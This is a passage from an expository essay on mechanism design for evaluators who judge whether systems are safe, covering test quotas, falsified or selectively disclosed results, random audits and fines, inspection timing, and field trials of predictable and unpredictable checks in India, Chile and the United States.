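Unlike the threatened coin toss, this lottery sometimes requires the evaluator to reject a system that is 90 per cent likely to be safe. The evaluator would rather accept such a system, so it needs some way to commit to the lottery. It also needs to know the developers' options fairly well. When λ is 0.8, accepting these systems 89 per cent of the time instead of 90 reduces accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. Accepting them 91 per cent of the time reduces it from 98.8 to 94.3 per cent, because developers with a perfect test then switch to the weaker one.

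### Limiting how many systems pass

If the evaluator can respond to the test's design as well as its result, it can replace the lottery with a fixed rule. It accepts every pass from a perfect test, but accepts a pass from any other test only if the posterior is at least 0.9 and the test passes slightly less than 30 per cent of all systems. A developer without a perfect test can meet this limit by randomly failing about one in ten of the systems that would otherwise have passed. The evaluator makes almost the same decisions as before, but the randomness is now in the developer's test and the evaluator's response to each result is certain.

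This resembles the quota rules in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, where Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026) let the receiver commit to a rule before the sender publicly chooses a test. A quota fixes how often the receiver will take each action, whatever test the sender chooses. Formally, if a test π produces posterior μ with probability π(μ), and the receiver then takes action a with probability α(a | π, μ), a quota q requires

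Σ π(μ) α(a | π, μ) = q(a)

for every action and every test. Subject to this, the receiver matches actions to results in whatever way suits it best. One of their examples is a chief executive who will dismiss 10 per cent of each division's staff and leaves the manager to design the performance reviews that determine who goes.

With a quota of 30 per cent, the evaluator accepts every system that passes a perfect test. Under the weaker test, 33.3 of every 100 systems pass but the evaluator can accept only 30, so it must accept each passing system with probability 0.9. The quota rule is then the same as the lottery. With a large batch, the evaluator could fill the places in any order unrelated to safety, but with a single system it has to randomise.

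Accepting with a probability equal to the posterior also accepts 30 per cent of systems, whatever the test, because the posteriors average 0.3. A quota uses those acceptances better because it gives them to the systems with the best results. Suppose a test produces posteriors of 0.1 and 0.5 equally often. An evaluator who accepts with a probability equal to the posterior is right 66 per cent of the time. With a 30 per cent quota, the evaluator is right 70 per cent of the time, because it accepts only systems from the better group.

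Bergemann and colleagues assume that the sender shares the receiver's interest in good decisions but also has a bias towards certain actions. The sender's payoff is

v(a, ω) = u(a, ω) + v_B(a),

where ω is the true state, u is the receiver's payoff and v_B is the bias. Under a quota, the bias contributes Σ q(a)v_B(a) whichever test the sender runs, so the sender chooses the test that is best for the receiver. This works even if the bias is very large. But a developer who cares only about acceptance is indifferent between all tests under a quota, and might run a useless one. The limit of slightly less than 30 per cent avoids this problem by giving a developer with a perfect test a small reward for using it.

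If the receiver knows which tests are possible, it can do equally well with a rule known as "shoot-the-agent". The receiver names the best available test and responds to any other with the action the sender likes least. But a sender that cannot run the named test gets that action whatever it does. Setting the bar at certainty had the same effect on developers who had only the weaker test.

In their main result, Bergemann and colleagues prove that a quota rule minimises worst-case regret, among all possible rules, for a receiver who knows neither the sender's bias nor which tests the sender can run. Worst-case regret is the most the receiver could lose compared with what it would have achieved had it known both. If a rule accepted more often after one test than after another, a sender with a strong enough bias might choose the less informative test to get the acceptance rate it preferred.

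Their method gives a quota of about 22.5 per cent when the prior is 0.3 and both mistakes are equally bad. The evaluator's regret is then at most 9 percentage points of accuracy. If it simply accepted whenever safety was more likely than not, its regret could be as high as 30 points. But if the developer has no informative test, the evaluator must still accept 22.5 per cent of systems blindly, and it is right 61 per cent of the time instead of the 70 per cent it would get by rejecting every system. An evaluator that wanted the highest guaranteed accuracy would therefore set the quota to zero.

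### Bars that the developer cannot see

The developer may not know the evaluator's bar, which is the lowest posterior the evaluator will accept. If G(μ) is the probability that the bar is at or below μ, a result with posterior μ is accepted with probability G(μ). For the developer, a hidden bar is therefore equivalent to an evaluator that randomises its response.

For example, suppose that some evaluators accept at a probability of 0.5 and others only at certainty, and the developer cannot tell which it faces. If fewer than half are lenient, a perfect test wins more acceptances than a test aimed at 0.5. Even the lenient evaluators then get full information, although they would have accepted on weaker evidence. The evaluators don't have to commit to anything, because each follows its own preferences.

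In general, the developer's choice depends on the shape of G. If G is convex, the bars are concentrated at the higher end, and a small chance of strong evidence is worth more to the developer than a larger chance of moderate evidence, so the developer reveals everything. If G is concave, the developer does best to reveal nothing, so that every system is judged by the average. The table compares three tests when 30 per cent of systems are safe.

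| Test | Acceptance if G(μ) = μ² | Acceptance if G(μ) = √μ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 30% | 30% |
| Test with posteriors 0 and 0.5 | 15% | 42% |
| No test | 9% | 55% |

Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, study this problem for a receiver with two possible actions. The working version of the article, by Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), also covers a sender that gives some weight ρ to the receiver's interests. If g is the density of the receiver's bar r, the sender should reveal everything when

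g′(r) + ρg(r)

is positive for every r, and nothing when it is always negative. With ρ = 0, these are the convex and concave cases. If quality takes many values and the density of bars is log-concave, as it is for a bell curve, the sender reveals low qualities exactly and pools everything above a threshold. When all the bars rise by the same amount, it raises the threshold and so reveals more.

A developer that doesn't know an evaluator's passing standard might ask how strict the evaluator is and offer a test to match. Kolotilin and colleagues show that, in their setting, the developer can do just as well by offering every evaluator the same test. This result can fail when the evaluator has more than two actions to choose from.

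A secret, random bar doesn't always beat a public one, however. Suppose the evaluator draws its bar at random between 0.4 and 0.6. The developer then does best by designing a test to reach 0.6, the top of the range, and the evaluator is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as with a public bar of 0.6.

### Checking the facts independently

The evaluator may also be able to investigate for itself. In *Information Design with Costly State Verification*, Yang (2024) gives the example of an online platform that recommends products to a customer. A product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the customer wants to buy only if the quality is above the price of 0.6. If the customer has no other source of information, the platform recommends everything above 0.2. Recommended products have an average quality of 0.6, so the customer buys them but gains nothing on average.

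Now suppose the customer can pay 0.01 to investigate, which reveals the true quality nine times in ten. The platform's best policy has three messages:

- It does not recommend products below 0.34, and the customer does not buy them.
- It tells the customer to buy immediately if the quality is between 0.50 and 0.92.
- It recommends the remaining products without that assurance, and the customer investigates before buying.

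The average quality of recommended products rises to 0.67, and the platform's chance of a sale falls from 80 to about 52 per cent. The customer now gains on average, without having committed to investigate. The platform gives the extra assurance for products whose quality is close to the price because this makes investigating less worthwhile. In Yang's model, the best policy is always deterministic and requires at most three messages.

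The platform changes its behaviour because the customer can choose when to investigate. If the customer instead learned the quality nine times in ten regardless of what the platform said, the platform would still recommend everything above 0.2, because its message could matter only the one time in ten when the customer knew nothing else. Such a random check improves the customer's decisions directly, but it does not lead the platform to reveal more.

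### Results that the developer can falsify

Now suppose the evaluator designs the test but the developer can tamper with it. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2018) study a sender who can, at no cost, make bad items produce the same results as good ones. The receiver observes how often the sender does this but cannot commit to an answer in advance.

A perfect test with two grades is then worthless to the evaluator. If 30 systems in 100 are safe and the bar is 0.5, the developer disguises 30 of the 70 unsafe systems as safe. The evaluator accepts 60 systems and makes 70 correct decisions, just as with the test at the start of this section.

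The evaluator can do better by adding a third grade and some noise. Without falsification, the following test gives these results.

| Grade | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 | 0 |
| Middle | 10 | 10 |
| Fail | 0 | 60 |

The middle grade gives a posterior of exactly 0.5, so the evaluator accepts both the top and the middle grade, for a total of 40 systems. If the developer disguises any unsafe systems, more of them receive the middle grade and the evaluator accepts only the top grade. The developer can disguise at most 30 unsafe systems, of which 20 get the top grade alongside the 20 safe ones. The evaluator again accepts 40 systems, so the developer gains nothing by cheating. The evaluator judges 90 systems in 100 correctly, compared with 70 for the two-grade test.

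Here the receiver's response to each grade is fixed, and the randomness lies in which systems get the middle grade. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best test has one failing grade and a continuum of passing ones. Good items never fail, but some bad ones pass. The receiver gets at least half the value of full information, and gets two thirds of it from the three-grade test in the example. The best test stays the same if the receiver cannot observe falsification directly, provided the sender submits a very large number of items.

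If the evaluator could commit to rejecting every system whenever it observed any falsification, it could get full information from a perfect test. Perez-Richet and Skreta think such commitment is often unrealistic, because employers and investors decide what to do only after seeing the scores. A perfect test also works if falsification is expensive enough.

### Extra tests that the developer does not report

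A developer that cannot alter a test result may still be able to repeat the test and hide the failures. If the test that passes 1 in 21 unsafe systems errs independently on each run, a developer that runs it ten times on an unsafe system has a 39 per cent chance of at least one pass. An evaluator that sees only one pass but knows about the ten attempts has a posterior of about 0.53 that the system is safe, instead of 0.9. If only safe systems can pass a test, a pass proves safety however many times the developer ran it, so an evaluator that requires certainty cannot be manipulated in this way.

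The problem is familiar from medicine. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) cite a study of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to submit results within a year. Sponsors met the deadline for only about 41 per cent of the trials. In the paper's model, the sender publicly commits to a first test, then can run further tests in private and reveal only the results it likes. The receiver does not know how many further tests the sender can run.

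If the receiver did know how many tests the sender could run, the sender could prove that it was hiding nothing. For example, a developer who could run exactly three more tests would run three uninformative ones and publish them all. If the receiver does not know the number, the effect depends on whether the sender would want to reveal more after its best first test. In the accept-or-reject example it would not, because a posterior of 0.5 is already enough for acceptance. Dai and colleagues show that the sender can then still get its full persuasion payoff in some equilibrium, and the evaluator is again right only 70 per cent of the time.

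When the evaluator can refuse a release, restrict it or allow it in full, the developer may have a reason to keep testing. Suppose that the evaluator grants a restricted release at a posterior of ⅓, worth 2 to the developer, and a full release at ⅔, worth 3. If 20 systems in 100 are safe, the developer's best single test passes those 20 and 40 unsafe ones, and all 60 get a restricted release. But a developer who could secretly run a perfect test would reveal a good result to get a full release. A developer who reveals nothing more is then less likely to have a safe system, so the posterior falls below ⅓ and the evaluator refuses a release. Dai and colleagues prove that, when the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about the number of tests, a sender in this position gets less than its persuasion payoff in every equilibrium.

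*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) goes further and lets the sender keep all its tests private, so the receiver sees only what the sender chooses to show. In the paper's example, half of all products are good, and the receiver adopts a product if its posterior probability that the product is good is at least ¾. A sender that could commit to one test would pass every good product and a third of the bad ones.

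Suppose instead that half of senders can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on. In equilibrium, each sender uses a stricter test that passes only a fifth of bad products, repeats it as often as it can, and shows a pass if it gets one. A pass taken at face value would give a posterior of ⅚. But a third of bad products eventually pass, so the receiver allows for the hidden failures and lowers this to ¾. It therefore adopts exactly as many good and bad products as it would if the sender had committed to a single test.

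## Audits that cost money and penalties for false claims

An evaluator that suspects hidden failures can have someone inspect the developer's files. In the models with a single check, the check was free, and a developer caught lying lost only acceptance. Now suppose the evaluator can audit as many claims as it is willing to pay for, and can perhaps fine a developer whose claim turns out to be false.

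### How many audits deter a lie

Suppose that a developer gains g if the evaluator accepts its false claim, loses F if an audit exposes it, and gets 0 if it admits the truth. If the evaluator audits each claim with probability π, a lie is worth

(1 − π)g − πF

on average. Lying doesn't pay once π reaches g/(g + F). If F is 4g, this rate is 0.2, so random audits deter lies for about a fifth of the cost of auditing everyone. As before, this works only if developers cannot tell in advance which claims the evaluator will pick.

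A larger fine allows fewer audits. With F at 99g, auditing one claim in a hundred is enough. Border and Sobel (1987) note in *Samurai Accountant* that economists often associate this idea with Becker and Stigler, who wrote about crime prevention around 1970. The size of the fine is limited, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns and courts may not allow a ruinous fine for a small lie. With no fine, every claim must be audited, so randomising saves nothing.

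Audits can also miss lies. If an audit exposes a false claim only with probability d, the required rate rises to

g/(d(g + F)).

With a fine of F = 4g and a detection probability of d = ½, the evaluator must audit 40 per cent of claims to deter lying. If d falls to 0.1, the required rate is 200 per cent, so lying is still worthwhile even if the evaluator audits every claim. To deter it, the evaluator could raise the fine to 9g and audit every claim, or keep the fine at 4g and audit each claim several times. Three audits that err independently expose a lie with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, which is more than the 20 per cent needed. Repeating audits does not help if they all miss the same lies.

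An audit may also condemn an honest developer. Suppose d is 0.8 and an audit finds fault with an honest claim 4 per cent of the time. With F = 4g, the evaluator audits a quarter of all claims, and 1 honest developer in 100 wrongly loses 5g (its acceptance, worth g, plus the fine). With F = 99g, the evaluator audits 1 claim in 80, and 1 honest developer in 2,000 wrongly loses 100g. The average loss per honest developer is 0.05g in both cases, but a risk-averse developer would much prefer the smaller fine. Duncan and Nolan (2014), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, study a risk-averse entrepreneur whose lender may dispute the firm's revenue reports. They find that the prospect of disputes favours limited penalties and non-random audits, even if the lender can commit to random ones.

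### When the only penalty is rejection

An evaluator that cannot impose fines can still reject a developer whose claim it finds to be false. Random audits are then no better than fixed ones, if one audit is enough to determine whether the whole claim is true.

To see why, suppose that 30 developers in 100 deserve acceptance. The evaluator gains B when it accepts one of these, loses L when it accepts an undeserving one, and pays k for each audit. Let a be the probability that it accepts a deserving developer, and φ the probability that it accepts one that admits to being undeserving. An undeserving developer that lies succeeds with a probability of at least a − π, so the evaluator must set π to at least a − φ to keep it honest. For every 100 developers, the evaluator's payoff is then

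30Ba − 70Lφ − 30k(a − φ).

This expression is linear in a and φ, and the evaluator has no reason to make φ larger than a. One of three policies is therefore at least as good as any mixture of them: rejecting everyone, accepting everyone, or auditing every claim and accepting those that prove true.

A fine of F multiplies the last term by g/(g + F) and doesn't move the corners. Random answers still don't help, but under the third rule the evaluator audits a random fraction of the claims. With F = 4g, it needs 6 audits on average instead of 30. In the earlier example with two attack teams, random checking helped even without a fine because the evaluator could check only one of two facts.

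Fixed rules can also be optimal when several people compete for one prize. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, trace the study of such problems without payments to a 2014 paper by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman. That paper's optimal rule resembles the one for the dean with a post to fill, except that the dean now pays to check claims instead of waiting for proof. Suppose the candidates' values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a check costs 0.08. The dean gives the post to a favoured department without checking, unless another department claims a value above 0.4. In that case, the dean checks the highest claim, which may be the favoured department's, and gives that department the post if the claim is true.

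A check is worth its cost only when the best rival is worth more than 0.4. The unchecked favourite is worth 0.5 on average. If the best rival is worth v, the better of the two is worth (1 + v²)/2 on average. Checking therefore gains v²/2, which exceeds the cost of 0.08 only when v is above 0.4. No department gains by lying, because the favourite cannot affect whether the dean runs a check and the others can win only after passing one.

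Erlanson and Kleiner reached a similar result in 2020 for a group choosing between a new policy and the status quo. Members can support their votes with specific claims, and the decision-maker verifies a claim whenever it would change the outcome.

### Borrowers and taxpayers

Much of the theory of costly audits concerns people who understate what they have. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, wanted to explain why firms borrow by promising a fixed sum, when a payment that varied with profits would share the risk better. In his model, only the firm sees its income unless someone pays for an audit. Without an audit, the payment has to be constant, because a firm that could choose between several payments would always report the income that led to the lowest one. The best contract with non-random audits therefore looks like ordinary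 debt. The firm pays a set amount if its income is high enough, and otherwise it goes through an audit, which resembles bankruptcy, and pays less.

Townsend himself showed that this contract can be wasteful. Suppose a firm's income is either low or high and the lender audits every report of low income. A firm with high income would lose everything if it lied, so it strictly prefers to tell the truth. It would still prefer the truth if the lender audited slightly less often, and fewer audits would spare low-income firms some of the cost. Townsend called the finding a "major criticism" of fixed audits.

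Border and Sobel worked out the best random audits when the payer is risk-neutral and cannot lose more than he has. In their example, a taxpayer's wealth is 1, 2 or 3, an audit costs 1, and the collector takes everything from anyone it catches lying. The following scheme raises the most, net of audit costs.

| Reported wealth | Share of taxpayers | Tax without an audit | Chance of an audit | Tax if an audit confirms the report |
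|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | ¼ | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | ¼ | 2.2 | 0 | – |

A taxpayer with 3 keeps 0.8 if he is honest. If he reports 1, he keeps 2 with probability 0.4, and if he reports 2, he keeps 1 with probability 0.8, so either lie also leaves him with 0.8 on average. The collector raises 1.1 per taxpayer after paying for audits. With fixed audits it can raise at most 1, for example by demanding 1 from everyone and auditing nobody, or by demanding 2 and auditing everyone who reports less.

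A taxpayer with 2 gets all his money back if an audit confirms his report. The refund lets the collector demand more from people who report 2 without taking more from them on average, which makes that report less attractive to someone with 3. Border and Sobel prove that an audit never leaves honest taxpayers worse off under any efficient scheme, and that lower reports lead to more audits. Their proof about honest taxpayers also works if taxpayers dislike risk, the case that Mookherjee and Png studied. Villamil (2005), in *Financial Contracts and Enforcement*, names the objection to fixed audits after Mookherjee and Png.

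Boyd and Smith (1993), in *How Good Are Standard Debt Contracts?*, adapted Border and Sobel's model to business loans and fitted it to American data. They estimated that a ban on random audits would cost between 0.003 and 0.03 per cent of a firm's initial assets, or $300 to $3,000 for a firm with $10 million, and certainly less than 0.12 per cent. They concluded that even modest costs of writing or enforcing a random contract could make ordinary debt the better choice.

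Lending seems a poor guide to what an evaluator would gain from random audits. A lender with a fixed contract audits only borrowers who fail to pay in full, so randomising may save little, whereas an evaluator with a fixed rule may have to audit every developer that claims to be safe.

### When the auditor would rather not audit

Once the threat of an audit has made everyone honest, the auditor, like the evaluator in the checking game, would rather save the cost of auditing. In Border and Sobel's scheme, the collector has a second reason to skip the audit, because auditing a taxpayer who has 2 leads to a full refund. If taxpayers expect the collector to seize everything after an audit, whatever it finds, the collector can do no better than a fixed scheme, and its revenue in the example falls back to 1. Border and Sobel compare the collector to brigands demanding tribute from a village, who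 would struggle to convince the villagers that they would ever give anything back.

The following inspection game illustrates a similar problem for an evaluator that cannot commit. The evaluator pays 1 for an audit and loses 10 if it accepts a false claim. The developer gains 1 from a successful lie and loses 4 if an audit exposes it. The evaluator's payoff is listed first.

| | Honest claim | False claim |
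|---|---|---|
| Accept without an audit | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |
| Audit | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer never lies, the evaluator stops auditing, but without audits the developer always lies. In equilibrium, each side randomises so that the other is indifferent between its two choices. The evaluator audits with probability 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The developer lies with probability 0.1, because the evaluator then loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average by skipping the audit, which equals the audit's cost.

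If the fine rises from 4 to 9, the evaluator audits half as often, but developers lie as often as before. The rate of lying depends on the cost of an audit and the harm from a false claim, neither of which has changed. With fewer audits, the share of cases in which a lie succeeds rises from 8 to 9 per cent.

| | Audit rate | Rate of lying | Evaluator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, fine of 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
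| No commitment, fine of 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Commitment, fine of 4 | just above 0.2 | 0 | about 0.2 |
| Commitment, fine of 9 | just above 0.1 | 0 | about 0.1 |

With commitment, the evaluator audits almost exactly as often, but nobody lies. A larger fine then saves it money.

These figures assume that the evaluator does not keep the fine. If it did, it would have a reason to look for liars, and the rate of lying would be 1/(10 + F), which falls from about 7 to about 5 per cent as the fine F rises from 4 to 9. Cheaper audits also reduce lying. If an audit cost 0.5, developers would lie 5 per cent of the time.

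Another remedy is to give the decision to someone else. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government that cannot commit to an audit policy can achieve the same welfare as if it could, by delegating the policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. Committing directly to those totals would not work as well. In the inspection game, the evaluator could pay an auditor to audit a fifth of all claims, so that the auditor would lose money by skipping audits even when everyone is honest.

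Fixed audits can also be optimal when the parties cannot commit. In Krasa and Villamil (2000), *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement is a Decision Variable*, a borrower chooses how much to pay, and the lender then decides whether to go to court. A random contract is best if both can commit to the original plan, but if they can revise it after the payment, simple debt is best under certain conditions.

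Villamil's explanation is that debt reveals little information. Going to court wastes money, so whenever the lender learns something new about the borrower's income from a payment, the two may be able to settle and share the savings. Under a debt contract, borrowers who can pay the full amount do so and the rest pay nothing, so the lender cannot tell the defaulters apart.

Suppose defaulters have 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability and court costs total 5. The largest settlement that every defaulter could pay is 10. Ignoring the small amount that the borrower can hide from the court, the lender recovers 15 on average by suing, so it wants to sue every time even without having committed to it. One of Krasa and Villamil's conditions is a comparison of this kind.

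### Many claimants and few auditors

With many claimants, the outcome may depend on what each expects the others to do. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) look for audit policies that work even if the claimants settle on the equilibrium worst for the agency paying them.

In one example, half of all claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. Someone entitled to 1 can claim 2, but pays a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie. If p is the audit rate for the higher claim, lying is worth 2 − 4p and honesty is worth 1, so these claimants prefer honesty when p is above ¼. At exactly ¼ they are indifferent, and if they all lie, the agency's payoff is 0.25 per claimant. At any rate just above ¼ they are all honest, and the payoff is close to 1.875. As in the checking game, the agency should therefore keep the audit rate slightly above the threshold.

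Das and colleagues prove that when each audit has a fixed cost, an agency gains no advantage by waiting to see how many people make each claim before it sets the audit rates, provided two conditions hold. The claimants must be so numerous that no individual affects the totals, and penalties must rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. An agency that waits can rule out the bad equilibria by threatening to audit everybody if the totals look wrong, but a fixed rate slightly above the minimum also rules them out.

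A limited number of audits creates a different problem, because each additional liar makes the others less likely to be audited. Suppose that 30 of 100 developers can truthfully claim to be safe, that F is 4g, and that the evaluator has staff for 10 audits. If only those 30 make the claim, the evaluator audits one in three, and no other developer would gain by joining them. If all 100 make it, the evaluator audits one in ten, and liars gain on average. Das and colleagues show that when the budget is too small, everyone making the highest claim is an equilibrium under any policy the agency adopts. In this example, the evaluator needs more than 20 audits to rule out that equilibrium.

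Their policies treat everyone who makes the same claim alike. An evaluator that can distinguish between developers can manage with 10 audits by publishing a list of all 100 in a fixed order. It audits at random among the first 45 developers on the list that claim to be safe, so each of these has at least a 22 per cent chance of being audited. The developer at the top of the list will always be among the 45 if it claims to be safe, so it won't lie. The second developer can work this out and won't lie either. The same reasoning applies all the way down the list, because no developer ever has more than 30 claimants ahead of it, so each expects to be among the 45 and stays honest. The evaluator must still choose at random which of the 45 to audit.

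Random audits can also be optimal when a receiver divides a good among several agents but can audit only some of them. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study this problem in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, where every agent wants as much of the good as possible. The best policy aims random audits at certain agents and also distorts the shares to keep everyone honest.

If the same agents return many times, losing future opportunities can replace a fine. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet study a planner who gives a resource to one of K agents in each of T rounds. The planner cannot charge the agents, does not know in advance how much they tend to value the resource, and can audit only the winner, after the allocation. If the planner audits winners at a constant rate, it must trade bad allocations against audits roughly one for one. With an adaptive policy, the expected welfare lost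 to bad allocations stays below a fixed multiple of K², however many rounds there are, and the number of audits grows only as K³ log T.

The deterrence formula helps explain why so few audits can be enough. Suppose a successful lie gains an agent as much as one round is worth to it, and the planner excludes anyone it catches from all later rounds. With n rounds still to come, the required audit rate is 1/(1 + n). These rates add up to about 7.5 audits over 1,000 rounds and 14.4 over a million. Most of the audits fall near the end, when an agent has little left to lose. The actual policy is more complicated, because the planner must also use reports the agents may have distorted to estimate how often each agent should win. It therefore lets agents flag estimates they think are wrong.

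### Fixed dates and surprise visits

An evaluator that monitors a system after its release must also decide when to inspect it. Suppose a developer can save money by neglecting its safeguards for a while, and each inspection looks for evidence of neglect since the last one. If the evidence disappeared as soon as the neglect ended, inspections on known dates would be useless, because the developer would restore the safeguards before each one. Surprise inspections would be little better than scheduled ones if the evidence lasted forever.

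Between these extremes, random dates allow fewer inspections. Let the probability that an inspection finds a lapse t months old be e^(−0.1t), and let F equal g, so that the developer needs to face at least an even chance of detection. With fixed dates, the most tempting moment for a lapse is just after an inspection, so the dates can be at most 6.9 months apart. If the evaluator instead inspects with a constant probability m per month, whatever happened before, the chance of detection is always

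m/(m + 0.1).

This reaches one half at m = 0.1, or one inspection every ten months on average. Random dates reduce the number of inspections by about 31 per cent. With fixed dates, the threat just before each inspection is stronger than it needs to be, whereas random dates keep it the same every day.

Fixed inspection dates have an advantage if the evaluator also wants current information about the system. When inspections come every ten months, the latest result is five months old on average. When they come at random times at the same average rate, it is ten months old on average, because much of the time falls in the longer gaps.

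Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz analysed this trade-off in 2020 for a firm that cares about its reputation for quality. Random inspections at a constant rate are optimal if the inspector mainly wants to give the firm incentives, while inspections at regular intervals are optimal if the inspector mainly wants information.

Whether random inspections are best can also depend on what the agent's effort achieves. In a 2023 paper, Ball and Knoepfle consider an agent on a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown, and a principal who fires the agent if an inspection shows that it has been shirking. Random inspections are optimal if effort mainly prevents breakdowns, and periodic ones if it mainly brings a breakthrough sooner. In the first case, a distant inspection does little to deter shirking, because an agent that shirks may well lose the project to a breakdown first. A random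 schedule deters it better because an inspection could always come soon.

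## Field trials of predictable and unpredictable checks

The argument for random checks assumes that people notice where and when checks happen and change their behaviour accordingly. If they don't, inspectors should go wherever violations are most common. Field studies in India, Chile and the United States suggest that people do notice. None of them tests a randomised response, because they varied only the choice of checks. In the Indian study, for example, a driver who failed a breath test faced the same penalty whether or not he could have foreseen the checkpoint.

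### Two randomised trials

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of drink-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. The chiefs of 223 police stations each named the three best places to catch drunk drivers. At 75 stations, officers set up checkpoints at the best place on the best day of the week, where possible. At 72 stations they moved among all three places on random days, and the remaining 76 stations ran no campaign. The campaigns lasted one to three months, with one to three checkpoints a week.

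Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, report a trial on the sale of hake, a fish that is illegal to catch or sell in Chile in September, when it breeds. Vendors travel in groups between street markets and sell in each one on set days of the week. In 2015, the fisheries agency sent inspectors to 83 of the 106 groups in the trial. It visited 39 of these on a predictable schedule, such as every Tuesday at 10 am, and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. To measure sales, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake on about 900 visits to stalls.

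The table shows the change relative to places without checks. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large between the two kinds of check if they worked equally well.

| Outcome | Predictable checks | Unpredictable checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time accidents, Rajasthan | −8% | −35% | 0.013 |
| Night-time deaths, Rajasthan | −22% | −36% | 0.49 |
| Stalls with hake for sale, Chile | −6 percentage points | −19 percentage points | 0.036 |

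None of the effects of predictable checks is statistically distinguishable from zero. Rotating checkpoints prevented about one night-time accident per station every three months, and the effect was almost as strong in the 90 days after the campaign as during it. The evidence on deaths is much weaker because deaths are rarer and the estimates less precise.

All the reported figures for Rajasthan favour rotation, but the size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The same paper's abstract reports that rotating checkpoints reduced accidents by 17 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent, but the results section gives these figures as the averages for all stations with a campaign. The trial's registry entry, AEA RCT Registry's *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, gives 29 and 30 per cent.

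The Rajasthan trial also cannot show how much unpredictability mattered, because the rotating checkpoints were harder to predict but also covered three roads instead of one. To separate the two effects, some stations would have had to rotate on a published timetable. Drivers could then have avoided the checkpoint each night, so it seems likely that unpredictability mattered.

The Chilean trial comes closer to isolating unpredictability, because the researchers kept the number of visits per week the same and varied only the day. But vendors sell in different markets on different days, so a random day also meant a random market. About half of the inspected groups were also in areas with a campaign asking consumers not to buy hake, although Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak find no sign that the campaign made inspections more effective. Sales fell by 36 percentage points even in markets with neither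 inspections nor a campaign, and the figures in the table are reductions on top of that.

### Moving to another road, market or day

Surveyors in Rajasthan counted the drunk drivers caught at each checkpoint, an average of 1.3 a night. The number fell by about 0.1 with each week of the campaign at stations with a fixed checkpoint, but hardly fell at stations with rotating checkpoints. There was no clear fall in accidents at the fixed stations, though there should have been if drivers there had stopped drinking. Many drivers had probably switched to other roads instead.

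In the week after the campaign, police held one last check on the second-best road in each area. Where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63 per cent fewer drunk drivers than in areas without a campaign. Where the checkpoint had been fixed, they caught 32 per cent fewer, although they had never checked that road before. The 32 per cent figure is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who saw a checkpoint on the best road expected one on the second-best too, and tried the third-best instead. This explanation comes from a model they fitted to the data, in which drivers initially think the third-best road is the least likely to have a checkpoint.

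In Chile, vendors shifted their illegal hake sales to markets that inspectors did not visit. A given vendor was more likely to sell hake on days and in markets without inspections. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the agency chose which of a group's markets to visit, partly for logistical reasons.

A known schedule also lets people behave well only on the day of the check. Under the Clean Air Act, some places in the United States measure air quality once every six days, on dates known in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on the other five days. Polluters appear to have cut emissions briefly when the monitors were on, especially when a city risked breaking the legal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate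 the cuts. According to an American Economic Association summary, the counties with the largest gaps between monitored and unmonitored days tend to have wood-product and mining industries.

Zou's study is not a randomised trial and does not include places with random monitoring days. Its strength is that the satellites give a second measurement, which the polluters had no reason to manipulate on particular dates.

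The American case shows that a predictable check can distort the inspector's information as well as weaken the incentive to behave. Suppose that, in each six-day cycle, pollution is 50 on the monitored day and 53 on the other five. The true average is 52.5, but the official average is 50. If the dates were random and secret, polluters could no longer single out the monitored days, and the official average would be correct apart from chance variation, even if they polluted as much as before. Regular inspections are a good source of information when conditions change slowly, but here polluters could reduce pollution for a single day.

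### What unpredictable timing leaves open

Even a surprise visit achieves little if the inspector does not detect the illegal sale. Over the month, Chilean vendors learned to hide hake in coolers behind the stall, or to put it on ice and claim they had bought it legally in August. Inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor who said the fish was frozen. By the end of September, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in areas with inspections were hiding it or presenting it as frozen. After four visits, almost all of those still selling did so.

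In the deterrence formula, these tricks reduce the probability that an audit exposes a violation. An agency that counted only hake on open display would have overestimated its success. Predictable and unpredictable inspections together reduced open sales by about 18 percentage points, but the estimated reduction for hake in any form was 13 points and not statistically significant.

More frequent visits may have helped vendors learn how inspectors search. Availability fell by 16 percentage points in groups that inspectors visited once a week, but by only 7 points in those they visited more often. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so it doesn't justify inspecting less, though it gives some reason to doubt that doubling the number of visits would double their effect.

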